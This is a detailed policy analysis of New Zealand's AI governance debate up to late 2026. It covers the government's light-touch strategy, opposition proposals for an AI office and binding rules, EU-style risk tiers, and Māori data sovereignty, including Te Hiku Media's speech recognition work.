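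Sixteen months later, Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand firms race to adopt AI, but policies lag*, reported that only 5.7 percent of the businesses tracked by MyHR had an AI policy, while as many as 87 percent of workplaces used AI. MyHR sells human resources advice to small and medium firms, so it benefits if they worry about not having a policy. And a firm of six people may well agree on rules without writing them down. Still, if the figures are roughly right, small firms have adopted AI much faster than they have adopted the government's advice on using it.

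### Risk, Māori and frontier AI in the strategy

MBIE promises to manage risks responsibly, but discusses them mainly as something that puts businesses off AI. It lists privacy, security, bias and the need for human oversight under the heading "perceived complexity, ethics, and risk". It mentions misuse when explaining why firms doubt AI's value, saying that media coverage of misuse, "dystopian scenarios" and job losses adds to their uncertainty. In the section on international work, MBIE lists protecting people from "harmful or negligent AI use" as one reason to join an initiative.

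The strategy does not mention catastrophic risk or frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It presents OpenAI and Google as companies that New Zealand should not try to compete with. It does not discuss what their models might be able to do in five years, or what the country would do if one of them proved dangerous.

One defence is that the strategy is a business document, subtitled "Accelerating Private Sector AI Adoption and Innovation". The 2024 Cabinet paper did mention AI safety talks abroad and left national security to another department. Officials have also published more speculative work. *Futurology*, a post by Tsai and Smith for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation at Stats NZ, says that current trends could lead to AI that can replace remote workers by the early 2030s. If they are right, that would affect many of the businesses MBIE was addressing. Someone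 deciding whether to train as an accountant or buy an accounting firm could learn more from that post than from the strategy.

The strategy makes very few commitments on Māori interests. It praises companies such as Te Hiku Media, whose speech recognition model transcribes the Māori language with 92 percent accuracy. A case study acknowledges that Māori knowledge and data are "both considered taonga", and that training AI on cultural knowledge without consent risks misappropriation and "loss of data sovereignty". In response, Te Puni Kōkiri, the ministry for Māori development, "is exploring ways" to prevent commercial misuse, Stats NZ's data ethics centre has published guidance, and New Zealand will monitor how other countries treat AI and intellectual property.

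The strategy never mentions the Treaty. Collins wrote a paragraph about it in 2024, where she reported meeting the Data Iwi Leaders' Group, which represents *iwi* (tribes) on data. She said there seemed to be "common acceptance" that the danger for Māori was missing out on AI's benefits. This is her account of the meeting, and many Māori experts are more concerned about who controls the data.

### How National and ACT defended the approach in 2026

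In October 2026 National's technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, told RNZ that the strategy was "proportionate to the risks that are there". She warned against regulating "hypothetical scenarios" and said National wanted New Zealand to be among the "fast followers of good practice", according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). National preferred to spread the work across departments rather than have a separate AI office or safety agency.

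There is a good argument for spreading oversight of AI across departments. Health officials know more about hospitals than an AI office would, and most of the questions about an AI tool that reads X-rays are about medicine. The arrangement works less well for a general-purpose model that hospitals, banks and schools all use, because no department has a particular reason to examine it.

Seymour, who was also Minister for Regulation, made a similar argument in September when Labour promised an AI office. He told RNZ that AI was already regulated because his ministry had issued guidance to every department, and that the Department of Internal Affairs already had an online safety regulator "called NetSafe". Netsafe is in fact an independent nonprofit. Guidance to departments on taking advantage of AI is not regulation in the usual sense, and it does not bind private companies.

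Neither party opposes every new rule. National promised to make AI data centres bring their own reliable power supply so that they would not push up household bills. A bill against sexual deepfakes from ACT's Laura McClure passed its first reading in May 2026. Both fit Collins's approach, in which ministers act once they see a specific problem. But the parties did little to explain the approach in writing during the campaign. National missed the deadline for the Science Media Centre's *2026 Election Q&A* (2026), which included questions on AI, and ACT declined to take part.

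### What businesses want from certainty

Some commercial lawyers agreed that the policy would reassure businesses. Buddle Findlay thought investors might take "particular assurance" from the 2024 paper, and Bell Gully's *NZ's AI strategy* listed regulatory clarity among the strategy's main points for business.

Other business groups wanted more than a promise of restraint. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Tuanz urges trust rules for New Zealand generative AI* that TUANZ, an association of technology users, had called for rules on explaining high-stakes decisions and a national standard for human oversight. TUANZ thought public trust would determine how widely people used AI. The AI Forum's *Empowering Organisations for Inclusive & Responsible AI Adoption in Aotearoa New Zealand* similarly argues that good governance increases trust and so supports innovation. The Forum, which has more than 230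 member organisations, also advises honouring the Treaty's principles. One expert went further, arguing in comments published by the Science Media Centre that the lack of regulatory certainty had "likely stifled innovation more than promoted it".

They disagree partly because "certainty" can mean knowing that no expensive new law is coming or knowing what the present law requires. Light-touch policy helps with the first, but not for long. Only 14 months after the strategy came out, the main opposition party was promising to replace the approach. Firms that sell in Europe must follow European law anyway. The second kind of certainty requires regulators to explain the law in detail, as the Commerce Commission began to do in November 2026, or courts to decide cases.

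### A small market and the cost of a wrong rule

New Zealand has about five million people. If it required OpenAI to change how it trains a model, the company could stop selling there. New Zealanders would then lose the product, and the model would be no safer. So a small country has good reason not to write its own rules for how companies build AI.

But this argument has limited force, because most of the rules proposed for New Zealand concern how local organisations use AI, and a bank in Christchurch can't leave the country to avoid explaining its loan decisions. A small country can also adopt rules that suppliers already meet elsewhere. New Zealand makes almost no cars, and accepts vehicles built to Japanese, European, Australian or American safety standards. This adds little work for carmakers, because they already comply. The system works because a binding rule lists the accepted standards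 and inspectors check imported vehicles against them.

A better argument for light-touch policy is that a wrong early rule is costly. If ministers had written a detailed law in 2023, they would have designed it for chatbots, and it might fit badly with AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Businesses would still be paying lawyers to interpret it. But a rule can avoid some of these problems by leaving the technology undefined, as the Algorithm Charter did in 2020.

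How bad it is to have no rule also depends on the type of harm. If a shop's chatbot gives customers wrong information about refunds, the government can wait for complaints, see what went wrong and then change the law. A few hundred people lose some money in the meantime, and most of them can get it back. Waiting is a poor plan for an AI-assisted pandemic, because proof that a rule was needed would come only after the pandemic had happened. When Simmonds sets aside "hypothetical scenarios", she sets aside ones that could do irreversible harm as well as fanciful ones. Light-touch policy is reasonable for most everyday uses of AI, but it offers no good way to deal with harm that can't be reversed.

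### Who does the following

Being a fast follower is meant to fill some of that gap. Other countries test the models and try out rules, and New Zealand copies what works. This makes a lot of sense for a country of its size, which could not match the testing done by Britain or the United States.

Acting on overseas safety research still takes work. Suppose Britain's AI safety institute found that outsiders could trick a popular AI agent into sending them a company's customer records. Someone in Wellington would have to read the report, find out which agencies and banks use the agent, work out whether the Privacy Act is enough, and persuade a minister to act. If each step fell to a different department with other priorities, the process could easily take six months, and by then a new agent would probably have replaced the old one.

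Collins's 2024 paper assigned some of this work to existing agencies. The foreign ministry was to track international initiatives, and the Government Chief Digital Officer was to keep in touch with counterparts abroad. But the paper provided no new money, so agencies had to fund the work themselves. In June 2025 the Chief Digital Officer also appointed an AI Expert Advisory Panel, according to Buddle Findlay's *Government Releases New Zealand's First AI Strategy*. A panel that advises on what it is shown cannot replace staff who follow developments every day. The agency that now does the Chief Digital Officer's work also faces job cuts.

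Seymour seemed to see the problem when he told RNZ on 2 October 2026 that there should be "somebody in government who is monitoring offshore developments" to make sure New Zealand really is a fast follower. This suggests he did not think anyone was clearly doing that job, more than two years after Cabinet had agreed to Collins's approach. His suggestion is close to a very small AI office, which National opposed. Five analysts, at an assumed $200,000 each including overheads, would cost $1 million a year, a tiny fraction of the gains the government expects from AI.

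New Zealand has not moved quickly so far. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Government greenlights AI adoption* (2025) notes that Singapore, also small and rich, published its first AI strategy in 2019 and its second in 2023. New Zealand's followed in 2025. Australia passed a federal law against sharing sexual deepfakes in 2024, while McClure's bill was still before a select committee when voting began in October 2026. Few politicians in either country would defend such images, and New Zealand could have copied Australia's law.

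## The case for binding rules and a national AI office

Andrew Lensen, a senior lecturer in AI at Victoria University of Wellington, criticised the national AI strategy in July 2025, the month it came out. In *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’*, he agreed with the government that New Zealand can't afford to build large AI models and should build products on top of foreign ones. But he thought the strategy would do little to help, because it offered companies no new money and promised to reduce barriers when New Zealand already had few.

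Lensen put New Zealand among the countries with the most relaxed approach to AI regulation, along with Japan and Singapore. In a 2024 survey he cited, 66 percent of New Zealanders said they were nervous about AI's effects. He thought they had reason to be, because a private firm could use AI to refuse someone a job, a bank loan or entry to a supermarket over something in their past. A model that learns from biased data will repeat the bias, and it can be impossible to work out how a modern model reached a decision.

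Probably the best argument for binding rules is that light-touch policy relies on people noticing a harm and complaining under existing laws. Suppose several rental agencies use software that marks down applicants with Māori or Pacific names. The Human Rights Act already bans that discrimination, but each family sees only its own rejection, and landlords reject most applicants anyway. Nobody outside the software company could see the pattern. A rule requiring the company to test for bias before selling the software could catch it without anyone having to complain.

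Lensen exaggerated when he called the strategy "essentially silent" on such risks. As he acknowledged, the business guidance released with it has useful material on detecting bias and on human oversight. He is right that the strategy never mentions the Treaty, though Karaitiana Taiuru, who advises on AI and Māori data, told the Science Media Centre that the documents contain tens of references to Māori, Māori data and tikanga. Lensen's main objection was that all the guidance is voluntary.

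### The open letter

In the second half of 2025, Lensen wrote an open letter to the leaders of both main parties, Christopher Luxon and Labour's Chris Hipkins. He wrote it with Chris McGavin, his co-director at the firm LensenMcGavin AI, and Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury. More than twenty AI experts signed it. They asked for rules that get stricter as the risk rises, and for a bipartisan effort to set up a national body to oversee AI. Support from both parties would matter to businesses because a law gives them little certainty if the next government plans to repeal it.

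In the Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, the authors and signatories did not all want the same law. McGavin would accept either a standalone AI Act or changes to existing statutes. Lensen thought the European Union's AI Act was a good starting point but more complex than New Zealand needs. Alistair Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University, opposed a New Zealand act that tried to govern how multinational companies develop AI. He wanted New Zealand law to govern how people use AI in the country, and groups of countries to oversee its development together.

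Michael Daubs of the University of Otago, who worked on digital policy at the Department of Internal Affairs until January 2025, called for binding rules in statute, including ways for people to get redress. He also wanted officials to start by finding the weaknesses in current law, the analysis the Privacy Commissioner had been waiting for.

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, signed the letter but warned that companies may leave strict countries for permissive ones, much as they move to places with low taxes. Like the government's argument about New Zealand's small market, his warning is a much stronger argument against rules on developing AI than against rules on using it.

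McGavin argued that New Zealand could benefit from being late, because it can write better rules by studying what other countries have tried. This is very close to the government's fast-follower argument, except that McGavin thought there was already enough to copy. The two models he named have since become less certain. One was Australia's proposal for mandatory "guardrails", but Australia has now chosen softer standards and national coordination, according to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. The other was the EU's AI Act. Lensen had praised the EU for resisting pressure to delay it, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. A country that wants to copy what works therefore has less evidence than might have been expected when the letter was written.

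### How risk tiers work

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. Most uses fall into the lowest tier, where the Act adds almost no obligations beyond ordinary law.

| Tier | Example | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Scoring people on their daily behaviour and treating those with low scores worse | The use is illegal |
| High risk | Ranking job applicants | Risk assessment, checks on the data, records and human oversight |
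| Limited risk | A shop's customer service chatbot | The shop's customers must know they are talking to a machine |
| Minimal risk | A spell checker | No special duties |

Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the company that makes the system. Before selling software that ranks job applicants, the company has to identify and reduce the risks, check the data for bias, and design the software so that a person can overrule it. The employer who buys the software has fewer duties, including following the instructions and assigning a competent person to oversee it.

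New Zealand's Algorithm Charter also uses risk ratings, but each agency rates its own algorithms, whereas European lawmakers wrote the list of high-risk uses into law. The Ministry of Social Development's imaginary fraud tool would very likely be on that list, because it includes systems that public bodies use to grant or withdraw benefits. The ministry could not avoid the duties by deciding that wrongly stopped payments were "improbable".

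A list has gaps, though. The EU's list names hiring and credit scoring but not private rentals, so it might not cover a property manager who used AI to rank rental applications. New Zealand's Parliament would have to decide whether to add rentals, and would face a similar choice each time someone found a new use for AI. Tiers also work best for systems with one purpose. A general-purpose model can both check spelling and rank job applicants, so the EU wrote separate rules for companies that make such models.

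### The burden on small firms

Lensen expected that tiers would not hurt productivity much unless a company was doing something risky. But some risky uses are ordinary, such as hiring people and choosing tenants, and small firms do these too. If a proper risk assessment took 40 hours, a bank would hardly notice, but a property manager with six staff would lose one of them for a week.

The European approach mostly solves this problem for firms that buy AI, because the maker does one assessment that serves every customer. It is harder on small firms that build AI, because a four-person start-up in Wellington would have to do much the same work as Microsoft, with far fewer customers to pay for it. New Zealand could reduce that cost by accepting an assessment done for the European market, as it accepts cars built to foreign safety standards. The start-up would then do the work once, and only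 if it built something in the high-risk tier.

Olivia Erdelyi, another signatory and a law lecturer at Canterbury, argued that uncertainty about the law was already keeping adoption of AI too low. She said that too much regulation, or the wrong type, was also harmful. Her case for regulation therefore depends on officials being able to tell good rules from bad ones.

### What Labour and the Greens promised

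In early August 2026 the Greens were the only party with an AI policy for the election, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where’s all the AI policy?* (2026). Labour published its plan on 9 September. Greens co-leader Chlöe Swarbrick launched a fuller plan, "Safe, sovereign AI", on 12 October.

The table compares the New Zealand Labour Party's *AI in New Zealand's Interests Action Plan* (2026) with the Green Party's promises. The Green promises come from the party's manifesto chapter *Technology helping, not harming* (2026) and from News Wire's account of the October plan.

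| | Labour | Greens |
|---|---|---|
| AI office | An Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet | An office in the same department that would grow into an independent AI Commission |
| Online regulator | An online safety regulator with a wider job than enforcing a social media ban for under-16s | An independent regulator for social media platforms, with a legal duty of care on the platforms |
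| Automated decisions | A person must remain accountable when a government decision affects access to a service | No fully automated decisions in public services that could make a substantive difference to someone's life |
| Openness | A published programme of the government's AI work | Public registers of the AI systems agencies use, and labels on AI-generated content |
| People's rights | A review of how privacy, consumer and employment protections apply to AI | A right to challenge AI-assisted decisions and to opt out of them |
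| Outside checks | A larger expert panel that reports directly to ministers | Audits of high-risk algorithms |

The Greens' plan has more of what the open letter's signatories wanted than Labour's does. Labour mostly promised to coordinate, review and set "expectations". The regulator it promised is for online safety, although RNZ's headline on the launch said Labour would set up an "AI regulator". None of the tasks Labour listed for the Office of AI involves enforcing anything against a private company. Its firmest commitments were a ban on sexual deepfakes, which ACT's bill also targets, and rules on power and water for data centres. It also promised a framework for paying creators when AI companies use their work.

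Labour's accountability rule responds to the law that lets the Ministry of Social Development automate decisions on benefits. In the web version of its plan, *AI in New Zealand's Interests*, the party says AI may not make decisions about people's lives on its own, but the rule requires only that a person be accountable. One senior manager could be accountable for 100,000 automated decisions without reading any of them. The Greens' ban would require a person to take part in each decision that matters. That person might still approve whatever the computer recommended, as most of MBIE's reviewers seem to have done with letters that Copilot drafted.

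A right to opt out might not be expensive. If 5 percent of 100,000 claimants asked for a person to assess their claim, and each assessment took half an hour, the ministry would need one or two extra staff. If half of the claimants asked, it would need about fifteen. The right makes less sense for a tool that looks for fraud, because people committing fraud would be the most likely to opt out. Parliament would therefore have to limit the right to some kinds of decision.

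The registers and audits would fill gaps that the Algorithm Charter's reviewers identified in 2021 and officials put off addressing. The public would learn from a register that the fraud tool exists, and an auditor could find out how often it flags honest people.

Trade unions welcomed Labour's plan. In the New Zealand Council of Trade Unions' *Workers must be at the centre of all AI policy* (2026), the council's president, Sandra Grey, said employers were forcing staff to use inadequate AI, monitoring them unacceptably and making large numbers redundant. She wanted regulation to protect workers' fundamental rights. Labour had promised less. One of its five "tests" for government decisions on AI is whether people have a real say in how their workplaces use it, but Labour offered workers no new legal right to that say. Its technology spokesperson, Reuben Davidson, also could not guarantee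 that no public servant would lose a job to AI.

### Opportunity's one line on AI

As of 6 December 2026, the governing parties still needed Opportunity's votes, so for now Opportunity's policy matters more than Labour's and the Greens' promises.

Before the campaign, the Opportunity Party's *The Next Economy* promised to "build a gold-standard regulatory environment for AI development", with details to follow in 2026. That could mean strict rules or rules that attract developers. The second seems more likely, because the pledge appears alongside promises to open more airspace to aerospace companies and encourage businesses to use gene editing. The party also wrote of AI "development", while most of the rules that academics want for New Zealand concern its use.

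The Opportunity Party's later and more detailed *Breakthrough Economy* names AI as one of the industries the party wants to grow. It includes $600 million a year for a tax credit on adopting technology, but no AI rules or AI office. The party's *Our Bottom Lines for 2026* (2026) sets five conditions, which cover competition, political donations and lobbying, health, the ocean, and climate, but not AI.

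Opportunity could still ask for an AI office, which would be easy for National to concede. Opportunity also promised to strengthen the Official Information Act and to limit urgency, the fast procedure that Parliament used for the law on automated benefit decisions. Both changes would help people who want to scrutinise government algorithms. But nothing Opportunity published suggests that it would hold up a coalition deal over AI.

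### Mudgway's case against focusing on frontier models

When academics renewed the call for a national AI office or institute in September 2026, Lensen told Mitchell that he would love to see a global agreement to slow AI down but found it hard to imagine. He said countries had managed to protect the ozone layer, but there was a clear alternative then and acting cost much less.

Mudgway thought such an agreement difficult but not hopeless, since countries had agreed to limit nuclear technology in tense times. Her main concern was that the debate leaves out harms AI already causes, and she was cautious about putting frontier model development at the centre of AI safety. People use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, and women and girls are disproportionately the targets. Those harms, she said, "do not depend on AI reaching some future level of capability". The products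 are sold in New Zealand wherever their makers are based, so New Zealand has its own harm to deal with.

This is persuasive as advice on what Parliament should do first. A good law on deepfakes could help people within a year, while a New Zealand law on how OpenAI trains its models would probably achieve nothing. Ministers also have limited attention, and a government that focused only on summits about superintelligence could easily neglect teenagers whose classmates are sharing fake nudes of them.

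But Mudgway's argument is about which harms are certain and already here, and it doesn't show that the others are small. A pandemic started with an AI model's help could kill thousands of New Zealanders, even if the chance in any one year is low. The two concerns also overlap more than her distinction suggests, because following frontier models is partly a way to learn which harms will come next. Ten years ago, convincing fake images were mostly a subject for researchers. Someone in Wellington paid to follow that research could have warned ministers long before schoolchildren had apps that make them.

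### Coordinating, regulating and testing

People who call for an AI office often have different jobs in mind. In the earlier example of an AI agent that outsiders can trick into leaking customer records, a testing body would find the flaw. A coordinating office would make sure hospitals, banks and ministries heard about it and knew what to do. A regulator could order them to stop using the agent until its maker fixed it. These jobs need different staff and legal powers, and someone can support one and oppose another.

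Labour's Office of AI would coordinate policy, develop standards for responsible use, set expectations for what agencies buy, watch for emerging risks and write a long-term workforce plan. Knott gave a good example of why this work is needed. The Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill would make search engines such as Google negotiate with New Zealand news companies over the use of their stories. After the bill was drafted, Google began putting AI summaries above its search results, which use the stories in a new way and give readers less reason to visit the news sites. Knott thought neither side of Parliament had properly recognised that the bill was now partly about AI. An official responsible for checking how every bill bears on AI might have noticed this.

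Seymour objected that Labour would duplicate an existing online safety regulator and his own ministry's guidance on AI. The first part of this objection is weak, because Labour's online regulator would be an expanded version of one the government was already planning. The guidance, the Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in action Guidance*, is for regulators that use AI in their own work. It is meant to complement the Public Service AI Framework, the Chief Digital Officer's guidance, the Algorithm Charter and the Privacy Act. Officials at a regulator who want to use AI now have five documents to read, from several sources, which is a fairly good argument for putting someone in charge of them.

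The duplication objection is much stronger against a new regulator with its own powers, which the Greens' AI Commission might become. If an AI agent leaked customer records, the Privacy Commissioner could already investigate, and a second body with power over the same leak would add cost and arguments about who should act. The biased rental software is a different problem, because nobody has to test it. Parliament could require testing and have an existing regulator enforce the requirement, so the case for new rules is stronger than the case for a new regulator.

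Labour gave no figure, so the cost is harder to judge. Davidson told RNZ that the document was an action plan, and the party said the office would come "from existing resources". That would mean moving people from other work while the public service is already shrinking. Five analysts could follow overseas developments and read bills, but the workforce plan alone, which Labour wanted to write with workers, employers, unions and industry, could keep them busy for a year. With no new money, the office would probably do most of the tasks on Labour's list badly.

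Testing needs engineers who can earn high salaries elsewhere, a lot of computing power and, for the newest models, the cooperation of the companies that make them. Knott wants New Zealand to have an AI safety institute, the kind of government body that does this work in Britain, largely so it can take part in international discussions. Labour did not include testing among its office's tasks, so the office would have to rely on other countries' results and would need at least one or two people who could understand them.

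## The case from Māori data sovereignty

Labour, the Greens and the open letter's signatories mostly disagree with the government about who should check AI and how strictly. Advocates of Māori data sovereignty begin with the data that goes into AI systems. They argue that Māori should have authority over data from or about them, whether a government agency or an overseas company holds it.

In its short brief *Principles of Māori Data Sovereignty* (2018), the Māori Data Sovereignty Network (Te Mana Raraunga) defines Māori data as digital or digitisable information about or from Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. That includes a recording of a Māori grandmother singing, a hospital's records of its Māori patients, and probably water-quality readings from a tribe's river.

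### Why data can be taonga

The argument begins with Te Mana Raraunga's view that all data has a *whakapapa*, or genealogy, because it comes from particular people, in a particular setting, for some purpose. A woman who recorded a lament in 1970 may have sung it for her family and the local radio station. Whoever holds the tape today has obligations to her descendants, much as a museum would if it held her family's carvings. The tape is a taonga, and its holder is a *kaitiaki*, a guardian who looks after it for others.

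If data is a taonga, the Māori text of the Treaty leaves authority over it with Māori. Te Mana Raraunga also relies on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples.

In *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, Chandran (2023) quoted Karaitiana Taiuru as saying that data "is like our land and natural resources". The comparison has limits. Tribes no longer had the land that the Crown confiscated in the 1860s, but a company that copies a tribe's recording leaves the original where it was. The tribe loses control over what others do with the copy, and perhaps some income.

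Parliament has recognised *te reo Māori* (the Māori language) as a taonga in statute, but it is less obvious that a Māori plumber's tax return is one. Te Mana Raraunga's *Our Charter* quotes Will Edwards, of the Ngāruahine tribe, who considers all data "potential taonga", depending on its usefulness to the collective. One tax return is of little use to a tribe, but a file of 100,000 returns could show where Māori incomes are falling and might be very useful to a tribe deciding where to invest.

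### The principles and the 2023 Model

Te Mana Raraunga sets out six principles:

- *Rangatiratanga* (authority): Māori control Māori data, from its creation to its reuse, and it stays in New Zealand whenever possible.
- *Whakapapa* (relationships): Records show where data came from and why, and use categories that serve Māori needs.
- *Whanaungatanga* (obligations): Those who hold data answer to the people it came from, and weigh individuals' rights against the group's.
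- *Kotahitanga* (collective benefit): Māori benefit from the data and build their own workforce to manage it.
- *Manaakitanga* (reciprocity): Collectors get free, prior and informed consent, and avoid analysis that stigmatises or blames Māori.
- *Kaitiakitanga* (guardianship): Māori custom governs access, and Māori decide which data is open and which is restricted.

Indigenous groups elsewhere make similar claims. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, promotes the CARE principles of collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Te Mana Raraunga's web page *Māori Data Governance Model* presents them as a complement to the FAIR principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two sets can conflict. A free online archive of elders' speeches could satisfy FAIR but violate the principle of authority to control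 if the speakers' tribes never agreed to it. A foreign company could also train a model on the archive without asking anyone.

Kukutai, Campbell-Kamariera and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to the public service in *Māori data governance model*. They wrote it for Te Kāhui Raraunga, the operational arm of the Data Iwi Leaders Group, as part of an agreement between that group and Stats NZ. They point out that Māori are more likely than other people to deal with a government agency, so they appear in more official databases. But agencies often don't collect the information that Māori communities need, or they make it hard to get. For example, an iwi's members might appear in thousands of benefit and court records while the iwi doesn't know how many of its children speak Māori.

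The Model has eight *pou* (pillars): workforce, infrastructure, collection, protection, access and sharing, use and reuse, quality, and classification. Agencies can rate their own progress against the actions listed under each. Access includes "repatriation", or returning data to the people it came from. Kukutai and colleagues also want investment in a data system outside the public sector, where iwi and *hapū* (subtribes) would hold their own data. Tikanga in Technology's *Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty* (2023) extends the same approach to algorithms, starting with control over them.

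Stats NZ welcomed the Model in *Release Of Te Kāhui Raraunga/Data Iwi Leaders Group Māori Data Governance Model*, but noted that the government had not considered any specific proposals. Soon afterwards, Te Whata, a platform that iwi designed and now run, published Māori data from the 2023 census. According to RNZ's *What the Census tells us about the Māori population* (2024), this was the first time census data had been released on a platform that the government did not own.

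### What the Waitangi Tribunal found

The Waitangi Tribunal considered Māori data in its Wai 2522 inquiry into the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific Rim countries. The agreement's electronic commerce chapter generally stops member governments from restricting the flow of business data across borders or making foreign companies keep data on local servers. The claimants feared that these rules would prevent New Zealand from setting up Māori control of data later.

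The Tribunal's third and final report came out in November 2021. MFAT's *Wai 2522 E-Commerce Report*, the foreign ministry's internal analysis, summarises the main finding that the Crown breached the Treaty principles of partnership and active protection of a taonga, *mātauranga Māori* (Māori knowledge), when it negotiated the chapter. The Tribunal attributed the breach to the Crown's lack of understanding. *Mātauranga Māori, Data and Digital Trade*, by Ngā Toki Whakarururanga, a Māori group that works on trade policy, puts more weight on how the rules restrict the systems of governance that Māori could adopt in future.

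People interpret the finding more or less broadly. In the ministry's summary, the taonga is Māori knowledge. In the slides for the 2025 lecture *Developments, cultural appropriation/taxation with Māori in AI and Data Governance*, Taiuru attributes to the Tribunal's reports a definition under which all Māori data is a taonga and subject to Māori governance. The narrower reading would cover traditional healing practices but probably not hospital bookings. The finding was not binding and did not change the agreement.

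It did prompt ministers to consider stronger protection for Māori data in later trade deals. Stirling, writing for *Farmers Weekly* in 2022, asked whether this would hurt farmers by making trading partners less willing to open their own markets. The answer probably depends on how much data the protection covers. An exemption for traditional knowledge would have almost no effect on a trading partner. But more than one in six New Zealanders is Māori, so an exemption for all data about Māori would apply to nearly every large database in the country, and a partner might well want something in return.

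The trade rules also matter less for the state's own data than the dispute suggests. The chapter does not apply to information that a government holds, so Inland Revenue could store all its tax records in New Zealand without breaching it.

### From collection to sharing the benefits

Suppose Health New Zealand wanted to train an AI model to predict which hospital patients will miss their appointments. The training data is 500,000 past bookings, of which perhaps 85,000 are for Māori patients.

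Those patients gave their details to get treatment. Kirikowhai Mikaere, the lead technician at Te Kāhui Raraunga, told RNZ that people have provided data without really giving permission for its use in AI development (*Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data*, 2025). In principle, the hospitals should therefore go back to the patients and ask for that permission. Asking 85,000 people would be slow, but Te Mana Raraunga allows for vaguer consent if stronger governance balances it. A Māori panel with the power to refuse would presumably count as stronger governance.

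Another problem is where to store the data. Te Mana Raraunga explains that data sovereignty usually means that data is subject to the laws of the country where it is stored. Māori advocates want Māori governance to apply wherever the data is, but local storage makes that easier. Taiuru sent official information requests to 39 public bodies and found that most stored their data in both New Zealand and Australia, or in Australia alone. Only three kept it entirely in New Zealand. According to the NZ Herald, agencies cite better security and lower costs as reasons for storing data offshore. The Data Iwi Leaders Group wants the government to invest in local storage.

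American courts can order American companies to hand over data they hold abroad, including data on a Microsoft-owned server in Auckland. Taiuru's principles for Māori AI include control of the servers, code and models as well as the data, on the grounds that "if we don't own it, we don't control it". This is a demanding standard, and iwi also find foreign hosting convenient. Of 85 tribal web domains that Taiuru checked, 62 had both their email and their websites hosted overseas, including membership databases.

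Before training the model, the hospitals would have to label which records are Māori and who should decide about them. Taiuru thinks some material, such as photographs of the dead and people's genealogies, should never go into generative AI. Appointment bookings are less sensitive, but without labels nobody could check how the model treats Māori.

The model might predict that Māori patients are more likely to miss appointments, and the hospitals might respond by double-booking their slots. Māori patients who did turn up would then wait longer. Following Te Mana Raraunga's principle against blaming Māori would lead the hospitals to ask why patients miss appointments, and they might find that the last bus leaves at three. Te Kāhui Raraunga's 2025 AI framework calls for regular bias checks and a way to change or abandon a system that proves prejudiced.

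Such checks need to start before a system is in use. Taiuru reports that a facial recognition trial at the Department of Internal Affairs gave inconsistent results for people with *moko*, traditional facial tattoos. He also reports that Māori communities do not fundamentally oppose the technology, but want to help design it so that developers fix such problems before it is used.

Finally, Māori should share in the benefits. The hospitals could give an iwi health provider the results for its area, so that the provider could run a van to the clinic. Some Māori organisations want to run such projects themselves. In August 2026, Waatea News' *Māori-Led AI* described a partnership with Te Puna Ora o Mataatua, a Māori organisation, that plans to explore uses of AI in housing, health and family services.

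### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

The best example of Māori data sovereignty in practice is Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitāia, near the top of the North Island. The station, which belongs to five Far North iwi, began broadcasting in about 1990 and kept its recordings. By 2017 it had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews with native speakers, but transcribing them by hand was slow and expensive. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes how the station and a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, set out to automate the transcription with money from New Zealand's Ka Hao Fund.

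A speech recogniser learns from recordings paired with correct transcripts. Te Hiku began by explaining the project to elders and asking them to read phrases aloud, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. It also needed recordings from children, middle-aged people and second-language learners, so it ran a public campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of recordings. That was enough to build the first automatic speech recogniser for te reo Māori (Mahelona and Jones, 2020, *Indigenous ASR*). Te Hiku also had 3,500 hours of partly labelled audio from native speakers, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

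*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station improved the model. As the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and the team changed the model's design, the share of words it got wrong fell from 27 to 10 percent. The team used designs from Mozilla and the American chip company NVIDIA, so data sovereignty did not require it to build everything itself.

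A lower error rate did not always mean a better model, though. One new version scored better overall because it could cope when a second person started speaking. But many native speakers in the north pronounce "wh" as "h", and the new model could no longer transcribe them correctly. It transcribed *whakamua* ("forward") as "haka mua", which is gibberish. The language specialists would not let the team release it. The team suspected that 930 extra hours of English were the cause, and fixed the problem by adding about 90 hours of speech from around the country and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. A foreign company would probably have released the flawed version, because the overall score had improved and none of its staff would have spoken the dialect.

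### The licence, and the objection to Whisper

Te Hiku uses *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licences to restrict how others use its tools and data. Kukutai (2024) writes in *Science* that the licence for one of its services bans surveillance, tracking and building large collections of the Māori language. A bank could presumably get permission to transcribe calls from Māori customers, but it could not keep the transcripts to train a competing model.

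Te Hiku accepts similar limits on what it borrows. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) reports that the public broadcaster gave Te Hiku access to archive recordings on condition that nobody made money from the access and that Te Hiku reused only what they had agreed. Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* reported that the station also received public money from MBIE, the ministry that later praised it in the national AI strategy.

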